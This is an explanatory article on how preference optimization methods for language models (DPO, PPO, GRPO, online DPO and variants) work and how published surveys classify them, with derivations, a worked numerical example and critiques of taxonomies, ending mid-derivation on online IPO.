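# How preference optimization algorithms are classified, and which classifications predict their behaviour

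## What a preference optimization algorithm consists of

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which responses are better. After training, the model should produce responses like the preferred ones more often and responses like the rejected ones less often. To make an assistant, developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes part of the appeal, which is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

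In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both stages with a single supervised loss called direct preference optimization (DPO). Dozens of variants followed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one codebase.

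Survey writers classify these methods along a few axes, such as online versus offline or reward-based versus reward-free. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) go further and call their own three axes "predictive", arguing that particular combinations of design choices lead to particular failures. Testing this empirically requires a clear account of the parts of an algorithm and some agreement on what would count as evidence.

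### The pipeline

Every method starts from a set of prompts. For each prompt, a model generates one or more responses. A judge, which may be a person, a stronger language model, or a program that checks a mathematical answer, then compares or scores them. A loss function turns the judgements into a number, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that number. Most methods also include an anchor, which keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point.

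The model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. That product is tiny for a response of a few hundred tokens, so the formulas below use logarithms. The anchor is usually a frozen model called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from.

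In DPO as first published, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. This produces a fixed dataset of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In practice, developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from a model they do not have. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a stand-in reference policy on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the stand-in and the model that generated the data.

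### From preferences to a best policy

A comparison tells you which response won, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model fills the gap by assuming that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this. The model is an assumption that real judgements violate. One score per response implies a consistent ranking, but, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, people's preferences can be circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons,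 and annotators differ from one another.

In RLHF a reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers fit it by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons. The policy then has to solve this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

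The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

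This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through it line by line, and the argument is short. Write the divergence as an expectation, so that the quantity to maximize for one prompt is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log g(x,y)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

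The function $g$ is the reference policy reweighted by reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution $q$. The expression above now equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \log Z(x)$. Nothing in $Z(x)$ depends on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments match. So the best policy is $q$ itself:

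$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{g(x,y)}{Z(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Reinforcement learning avoids computing it by approaching the optimum through repeated sampling, while DPO eliminates it algebraically.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Take the logarithm of both sides of the solution and rearrange for the reward:

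$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, ask that the recorded preferences be as probable as possible, and the DPO loss follows:

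$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho), \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

averaged over the dataset. The symbol $\rho$ for the margin comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single response is the implicit reward, the score that the policy itself assigns to that response.

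Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds only at the optimum, and a training run may stop well short of it. As Raheja and Pochhi put it, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution.

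### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "Sydney". The reference policy favours the wrong answer. Here are two policies that training might produce, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Probability of "Sydney" (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
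| Probability of everything else | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Margin $\rho$ | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

For policy A, the log-ratio is log(0.36/0.20) = 0.588 for the chosen response and log(0.24/0.40) = −0.511 for the rejected one. The margin is the difference, 1.099, which is log 3 because the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" have tripled from 1:2 to 3:2. The sigmoid of 0.1 × 1.099 is 0.527, and the negative logarithm of 0.527 is 0.640.

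Policy B has the same margin and loss, but it gives the right answer less often than the reference did. Most of its probability has moved to responses that nobody judged. This is called likelihood displacement, and it also happens outside toy examples. Lambert shows a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the log-probability of chosen responses can still fall.

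In the same example, setting $\beta$ to 1 lowers the loss from 0.640 to 0.288, even though policy A is unchanged. The loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product, so, as Kruzhilov (2026) argues in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, loss values from runs with different $\beta$ are not comparable. $\beta$ also affects the size of the training steps, as well as the distance from the reference. At the start of training, the margin is zero and the gradient with respect to it has size $\beta/2$, so a smaller $\beta$ means smaller steps. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The policy moved furthest at $\beta = 0.002$ (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token), less far at 0.01 (0.54), and hardly at all at the smallest values, although a smaller $\beta$ is usually expected to allow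 more movement. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide part of this effect because they rescale the steps.

### PPO and GRPO

The two most important reinforcement learning algorithms for comparison keep the reward model and generate new responses throughout training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO generates a batch of responses, scores them, and makes a token more likely if the outcome was better than a second network, the value model, predicted. It takes several passes over each batch and clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one (to between 0.8 and 1.2, for example), so that moving the policy further on the same batch brings no gain. Developers who apply PPO to language models normally subtract a KL penalty from the reward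 at each token.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model, typically about as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. Because each response is evaluated only relative to the others in its group, GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

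### Five choices

*DeepSeekMath* also contains an early attempt to describe all these methods in a common framework. It splits the gradient of any method into a data source, a reward function, and a coefficient that sets how strongly each response is reinforced or penalized. A finer split into five choices better matches the axes used to classify methods in the literature.

| Choice | Axis | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
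|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates the responses | On-policy or off-policy | Reference policy, or whichever models wrote a public dataset | Current policy, with several passes per batch | Current policy, in groups |
| When they are judged | Online or offline | Before training | During training | During training |
| What carries the reward | Reward-based or reward-free | The policy itself, as implicit reward | Reward model | Reward model |
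| What the loss compares, and its shape | Unpaired, pairwise or listwise; loss shape | Chosen against rejected; logistic | Outcome against the value model's forecast; clipped | Response against its group's mean; clipped |
| What anchors the policy | Reference model and divergence | Reference policy inside the loss | KL penalty in the reward | KL penalty in the loss |

Most named variants of DPO change one or two rows. IPO and SLiC replace the logistic curve with other curves, KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model. Lambert calls the group direct alignment algorithms, meaning methods that train on preference data with a supervised loss and no separate reinforcement learning stage.

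Some algorithms fit their categories in the table only approximately. PPO counts as on-policy, but by its second pass over a batch the policy has changed, so the responses come from a slightly older version. DPO counts as reward-free, but its derivation relies on a reward function.

Switching from DPO to PPO changes every row. If PPO performs better than DPO, that result helps someone choose between them, but it can't be attributed to any one axis.

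### When an axis predicts behaviour

An axis of classification predicts behaviour if changing it shifts outcomes consistently across models and datasets when the other axes are held fixed and hyperparameters are tuned. Each of these conditions rules out a kind of evidence that is common in this literature.

Tuning is probably the part researchers skip most easily. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. At four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, which means the best model would beat the worst in about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The whole gain from DPO over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. A careless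 choice of learning rate can therefore produce a gap larger than the whole benefit of DPO training, and a reader could easily mistake that gap for a difference between algorithms.

Researchers also cannot tune once and reuse the result. Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets. In an experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), one method's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark went from 2.43% to 23.45% as one hyperparameter went from 1 to 1/100. The model's win rate before preference training was 15.11%. The best value of the hyperparameter was different for another model family. "Held fixed" therefore has to mean that the other four choices stay the same, while the learning rate, $\beta$ and similar settings are tuned separately for each version.

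Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing settings. Across the Qwen3 models, its rank correlation with benchmark results was between 0.10 and 0.18, and at 0.6 billion parameters the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on chat benchmarks. Tuning has to use benchmark results instead, which takes a lot of compute, though Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of a run gives a useful ranking of settings.

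A clean test of the loss also requires keeping the rest of the training setup the same. Li came close, using the same model family, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but at seven billion SimPO scored higher, with 85.8% against 83.9%. In a separate comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

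If the standard above is right, I would not give either result much weight, because Li used published default settings instead of tuning each method. In the comparison across sizes, both DPO and SimPO ran at $\beta = 0.1$, but DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over tokens and SimPO multiplies it by an average, so the same value gives SimPO a much weaker signal. The significance test was also strict. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO across five seeds did not pass it, so there could still be real differences of a few points where Li found "no significant winner".

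The word "outcomes" also needs pinning down, since methods can look good on one measure and bad on another. Four recur.

The most common measure is win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. The judge is now usually another language model. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used GPT-5-nano as the judge, randomized the order of responses, and compared its choices with people's on a question-answering task. GPT-5-nano agreed with people 62–80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (69–77%). Win rate may carry little information for very small models. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same settings, and the rankings agreed closely when the models being judged had at least 1.7 billion parameters, but not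 when they had 0.6 billion.

Measuring quality at a given KL divergence takes into account how far the policy has moved from its reference. As that distance grows, the learned reward keeps rising, while true quality rises, peaks and then falls, a decline called overoptimization. Two methods compared at the end of training may differ in quality only because they have moved different distances along similar curves. Comparing them at equal divergence rules out this explanation.

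The probability of chosen responses has to be logged separately, because the loss does not reveal it, as policies A and B showed.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the preference data did not cover. Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three general reasoning benchmarks after training on mathematics. The models averaged 59.30% before this training, and every method's final average was within 0.29 points of that. Forgetting is unlikely in short runs at a low learning rate like these, so the result is reassuring only about similar runs.

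## How published surveys sort the methods

Survey writers mostly agree on the parts of an algorithm, but not on which part to sort by first. Some sort loss functions, some sort whole training runs, and some sort research papers by the problem each paper addresses.

### Sorting by what the loss needs

Earlier surveys usually put reinforcement learning methods on one side and supervised methods such as DPO on the other. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, reject this division because they think it separates two groups of researchers working on the same problem. They break training into model, data, feedback and algorithm. Feedback includes a person's label, a reward model's score, a stronger language model's evaluation and a rule that checks an answer.

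Gao and colleagues also do not classify algorithms as online or offline, because in their view the label describes how someone runs an algorithm. DPO, for example, is offline when it trains on pairs judged in advance and online when an evaluator judges newly generated pairs. The loss is the same in both cases. They likewise treat on-policy and off-policy as properties of the data. Their definition of on-policy is strict enough that responses sampled from the starting model count as off-policy after the first training step.

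The remaining basis for sorting algorithms is the data each update requires. A pointwise method can learn from one response at a time, a pairwise method needs two responses to compare, and a listwise method needs a ranked set. PPO and KTO are both pointwise, although PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm and KTO is a supervised loss. DPO, IPO and SLiC are pairwise. The classification also includes training-free methods, which change the prompt or the output but not the model's weights.

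Gao and colleagues justify ignoring the reinforcement learning divide with a formula that they take from *DeepSeekMath*. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the gradient of any of these methods has the form

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\delta_t\,g_t\Big]$$

Here $g_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. The gradient coefficient $\delta_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. $\mathcal{D}$ is the data source. Two methods can therefore differ only in the responses they train on and the coefficient they assign to each token.

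*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula and works out the coefficient for one method after another. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets the first and last answers right. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains only on correct answers, gives the four answers coefficients of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Online RFT uses the same coefficients but takes its answers from the current policy instead of the frozen starting model, so comparing it with RFT isolates the effect of the data source. If we ignore its clipping and KL penalty, GRPO differs from online RFT only in its coefficients, which are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the coefficients.

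The same authors show that the KL penalty works as a deduction from the reward, which is how developers usually apply it in PPO. The RLHF objective for one prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta\,\big(r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$. The policy appears twice, so the product rule gives two terms. Differentiating the policy inside the logarithm gives $-\beta\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The other term has the coefficient $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the reward minus the penalty. The derivation needs responses sampled from the current policy, so it does not carry over to a fixed dataset.

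DPO fits the formula less neatly. Its gradient sums over a response's tokens instead of averaging over them, so the coefficient must include the response's length to cancel the $1/|y|$. The coefficient is $|y_w|\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ for a chosen response and $-|y_l|\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ for a rejected one. Both contain the margin $\rho$, so each response's coefficient depends on the other response in the pair.

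The formula is useful for designing experiments, but it is weak evidence that the methods have much in common. By the chain rule, any loss computed from the policy's token log-probabilities has a gradient of this form. The formula also doesn't show which differences in $\delta$ matter.

### Sorting by where the responses come from

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the distinction between online and offline methods that Gao and colleagues removed. It makes this division first, following the usual practice in reinforcement learning. In online methods, the policy generates examples during training and learns from them, while offline methods use data collected beforehand. The survey then divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy, depending on whether the model being trained generates the examples.

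The survey's remaining categories are modality (text, speech or images), language, and whether rewards apply to whole samples or to single tokens. These make sense for a survey that covers image generators, but they hardly separate text algorithms. DPO, KTO and SimPO have identical entries in every column. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies, differs from these three only in being online.

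More recent work still distinguishes between on-policy and off-policy training responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods first by this distinction and criticizes surveys that sort by historical labels or families of objectives.

The documentation of Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source library for training language models, similarly groups its trainers (one for each method or group of methods) into online methods, offline methods, reward modelling and knowledge distillation. The online trainers include GRPO, PPO, online DPO and Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning. The offline trainers include DPO, KTO, ORPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The grouping matters to users because an online trainer has to generate text while it trains. All but one of the online trainers support vLLM, a program for fast text generation, and none of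 the offline trainers do.

The developers do not build this grouping into the code, however. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that they decided against a shared base class for offline trainers. They keep separate implementations of DPO and KTO, even where this duplicates code, because nobody knows how each method will develop. Their example of an assumption that did not last is the need for a reward model. PPO made a learned reward model look essential, DPO made it optional, and GRPO-style training on mathematics and code brought rewards back as programs that check answers.

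The same announcement uses different headings, "preference post-training" and "RL post-training", to compare TRL with other libraries. In the column for the OAT library, it puts online DPO under RL and XPO under preference, while TRL's documentation lists both as online methods.

### Sorting by component or by problem

The survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues is a rewrite of an earlier one that used a quite different scheme. In the earlier version, *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) divided the field into reward models, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization, subdivided these into 13 directions, and coded 33 methods on all 13. This detail is useful for comparing methods. DPO and KTO, for example, differ only in their feedback codes.

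Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, organize the literature by research question to help readers see where work on DPO is heading. Four of their questions concern design choices: the implicit reward, the KL coefficient and reference model, the type of feedback, and online training. The other two concern problems: reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted, and the alignment tax, which is the forgetting that can follow preference training.

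Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, criticize all four 2024 surveys. They think Gao and colleagues and Winata and colleagues oversimplify and miss technical distinctions within their broad categories. They say the concepts in Wang and colleagues' first scheme overlap, since reinforcement learning is itself a kind of optimization. They also say Xiao and colleagues' isolated research questions break up the connections between methods.

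The criticism of Winata and colleagues seems fair, since DPO, KTO and SimPO have identical entries. It is less fair to Gao and colleagues, whose rule separates KTO from DPO. The categories in the 13-direction scheme do overlap. Wang and colleagues discuss SimPO under reference-free reinforcement learning, although it involves no reinforcement learning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) avoids that problem. It compares methods by reward modelling, feedback mechanism and optimization strategy, which is nearly the same list without the reinforcement learning heading.

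Liu and colleagues, who also benchmark several DPO variants, propose four dimensions: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. They say that these come from different components of the DPO loss. Two of them clearly do, since the data strategy determines the pairs over which the loss is averaged, and the constraint mechanism corresponds to the reference policy and $\beta$. The learning framework, which includes the choice between online and offline training, matches no term in the loss because it concerns when the pairs are collected.

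Model property differs from the other categories because it describes a result of training. Liu and colleagues' example is length bias, the tendency of trained models to write longer responses, which developers could try to reduce by changing the data, the loss or the anchor. Grouping methods by the problem they address may help someone who has that problem, but it can't show whether design choices predict behaviour, because the behaviour is already part of the classification.

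### Six methods under eight schemes

The table below places six methods under the schemes described so far and under Raheja and Pochhi's scheme, whose three axes are the preference model, regularization and data distribution. Italics mark placements that follow from a scheme's stated rule, and the rest come from the sources' own lists and discussions. A dash means the method falls outside the scheme.

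| Scheme | DPO | Online DPO | KTO | SimPO | GRPO | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Pairwise | Pairwise | Pointwise | *Pairwise* | Separate appendix | *Pairwise* |
| Winata and colleagues | Offline | Online | Offline | Offline | Online | Online |
| Wang and colleagues, first version | Off-policy, offline | Off-policy, online (self-rewarding models) | Off-policy, offline | Off-policy, offline | — | On-policy, offline |
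| Wang and colleagues, rewritten version | Offline | On-policy | *Offline* | *Offline* | Verifiable rewards | On-policy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Starting point | Online DPO | Feedback | *Reference model; reward hacking* | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting point | Learning framework | *Data strategy* | *Constraint mechanism; model property* | Background only | *Learning framework* |
| Raheja and Pochhi | Bradley-Terry; implicit KL; offline | Hybrid | Prospect theory; implicit KL; offline | Bradley-Terry; target margin; offline | Bradley-Terry; group relative; online | Nash preference model |
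| Hugging Face | Offline | Online | Offline | No trainer of its own | Online | Online |

The sources disagree most obviously about Nash-MD. Winata and colleagues and Hugging Face call it online, while the first version of Wang and colleagues' survey classifies Nash learning as on-policy and offline. They disagree because their definitions differ. Wang and colleagues call a method offline if it uses only an already collected dataset of preferences, even if the policy writes new responses throughout training and a learned model scores them. They also classify InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with PPO, as on-policy and offline, because people had supplied all the comparisons before the reinforcement learning began.

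Under this definition, none of the 33 methods in Wang and colleagues' table is both on-policy and online, the combination that Gao and colleagues regard as typical of online training. Four are off-policy and online, which Gao and colleagues call relatively rare. Both surveys date from 2024 and cover many of the same algorithms, but "online methods" refers to a different set in each, so findings about online methods in one survey don't necessarily apply to those in the other.

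The two versions of Wang and colleagues' survey classify iterative DPO differently. The first lists self-rewarding language models, which generate and judge their own training pairs in rounds, as off-policy. The rewritten version puts iterative DPO in a chapter on on-policy methods and DPO in the next chapter, on offline methods, so the two chapter titles use labels from different axes. Either placement of iterative DPO is defensible, because the current policy generates each round's responses but then changes as it trains on them.

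SimPO is hard to classify because it makes several changes at once. It drops the reference model, averages over tokens, and adds a target margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Raheja and Pochhi classify the margin as SimPO's form of regularization. That is questionable, because the margin is a constant in the loss and doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

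Their entry for GRPO has a similar problem. It lists the preference model as Bradley-Terry and the regularization as "group relative". But GRPO has no preference model when a program checks the answers, and subtracting the group's mean reward only centres the learning signal. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. Liu and colleagues' taxonomy includes a method abbreviated GRPO that is unrelated to group relative policy optimization and minimizes the loss for the worst-off group of annotators.

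### Checking the claim to prediction

Raheja and Pochhi want a taxonomy to help practitioners choose a method, which is more than the other writers ask of one. They complain that practitioners have dozens of methods and no clear guidance, and they offer a decision guide based on three axes: preference model, regularization and data distribution. The preference model is the assumption that connects rewards to choices, such as Bradley-Terry for pairs or Plackett-Luce, its extension to rankings. Regularization covers explicit KL penalties, the implicit constraint in DPO, and other divergences. Data distribution is whether the data are online, offline or hybrid. They describe the axes as orthogonal and present the methods as special cases of one general loss. They call this loss ΨPO, but the formula they give is the one Tang and colleagues use in *Generalized Preference Optimization*.

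Their introduction makes three predictions. Length hacking, where a model learns to write longer responses because they score better, comes from a biased reward model combined with too little regularization. Mode collapse, where a model keeps giving nearly the same answers, comes from overly strong KL penalties. Likelihood displacement comes from the limits of offline data.

A table later in the paper lists the causes of these failures again, but two of the three differ from those in the introduction. The table attributes mode collapse to weak regularization and suggests a stronger KL penalty, which is the opposite of the introduction's account.

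The exact solution to the RLHF problem, $\pi^* \propto e^{r/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, supports the table. Suppose the reference policy answers "Canberra" 20% of the time when asked for Australia's capital, and that "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. With a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 10$), the optimal policy answers "Canberra" 21.6% of the time. With a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$), it does so 99.98% of the time. Settling on one answer is useful for a factual question, but the same arithmetic applies to requests for a poem, where variety is desirable. A very strong penalty preserves the reference policy's variety. Raheja and Pochhi's own theorem on "preference collapse" also supports the table, since it shows that the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response when there is no KL penalty.

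The introduction's version may come from a different finding. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have tried other divergences because they found that the usual KL divergence reduces the diversity of responses. That finding bears on which divergence to use, but it doesn't imply that a stronger penalty causes more collapse.

For likelihood displacement, the table blames an asymmetry in DPO's gradient instead of offline data. Raheja and Pochhi state the asymmetry as an inequality: the loss is more sensitive to the log-probability of the rejected response than to that of the chosen one, whenever the chosen response is the more probable. This is wrong as written. Differentiating the DPO loss gives

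$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

and the two are always equal in size. The inequality does hold for the probabilities themselves, because differentiating with respect to a probability divides by it. For policy A in the Australian example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the sizes are 0.131 for "Canberra" (probability 0.36) and 0.197 for "Sydney" (probability 0.24).

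Each explanation can be tested with a different experiment. If offline data causes displacement, judging fresh responses should prevent it even with the DPO loss unchanged. If the loss is responsible, changing it should help on the same fixed dataset. In their table, Raheja and Pochhi suggest regularization or IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared one. IPO may not be enough, because its loss, like DPO's, depends on the two responses only through the margin and is therefore the same for policies A and B.

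The explanation of length hacking is more consistent, but both the cause and the remedy fall outside the three axes of preference model, regularization and data distribution. Raheja and Pochhi trace the problem to annotators and reward models that prefer longer responses even when quality is the same, and their table lists length normalization as the remedy.

Raheja and Pochhi's most useful prediction is about coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those the policy could come to produce. They cite a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy's responses, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's. They infer that PPO should do better when preference data is narrow, and that DPO should do well when it is diverse. This prediction can be tested, which is not true of most of the schemes above. So far, however,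 they have used it only to explain published comparisons of PPO and DPO by other researchers, and such comparisons change every axis at once. They also treat "online" as equivalent to "on-policy", so even if the prediction held, it would not show whether the benefit came from judging new responses or from having the current policy write them.

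## Online and offline: whether new responses are judged during training

A method is online if a judge evaluates newly generated responses during training, and offline if every judgement exists before training starts. A method is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy rather than an older version or another source. Many papers treat "online" and "on-policy" as the same thing because the two properties usually occur together, but online and offline methods can each be on-policy or off-policy, and all four combinations exist.

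| | Current policy writes the responses | Another source writes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgements made during training** | Online DPO: the policy writes two responses and a language model picks the better one | IPO-MD: a blend of the current policy and the reference policy writes the pair, and a preference model judges it |
| **Judgements made before training** | Replay: a second run trains on the saved pairs of an online run, in their original order | DPO on a public dataset |

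PPO is online by this definition even when its reward model was trained on a fixed dataset, because the reward model scores new responses throughout training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which learning is online only if the current policy also generated the responses. Its table of six methods has separate columns for on-policy generation and online feedback, but the two columns match in every row.

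### The same loss, online and offline

Guo and colleagues made DPO online without changing its loss. At each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model judges which is better, and an ordinary DPO step on that pair updates the policy. The judge scores the pair in both orders and averages the results, because the order of the responses tends to affect a language model's judgement. The responses depend on the policy's weights, but the gradient calculation leaves out this dependence, as if the pair came from a dataset.

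People could in principle judge the responses, but in these experiments the policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps, or about 256,000 samples.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of the three Google models in the study. Human raters compared each online model with an offline model trained on existing human preferences. TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarize.

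| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

Online DPO also wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer, but it still scored higher when the researchers compared responses of similar length.

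These differences are large, but timing is only one of three things that changed. The online policy also wrote its own training responses, and a large language model replaced the human annotators. On TL;DR, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of automatic comparisons when PaLM 2-L judged the training responses, 47% when the middle-sized PaLM 2-S did, and 36% when PaLM 2-XS did. The advantage over human-labelled offline data disappeared when the judge was no larger than the policy. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

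### What online IPO converges to

Moving a loss online can also change its optimum. IPO's loss is $(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so it pulls the margin towards a fixed target. Suppose the responses in an offline dataset come from a distribution $\mu$, and write $p(y\succ\mu)$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$. The policy that minimizes the offline loss is

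$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$$

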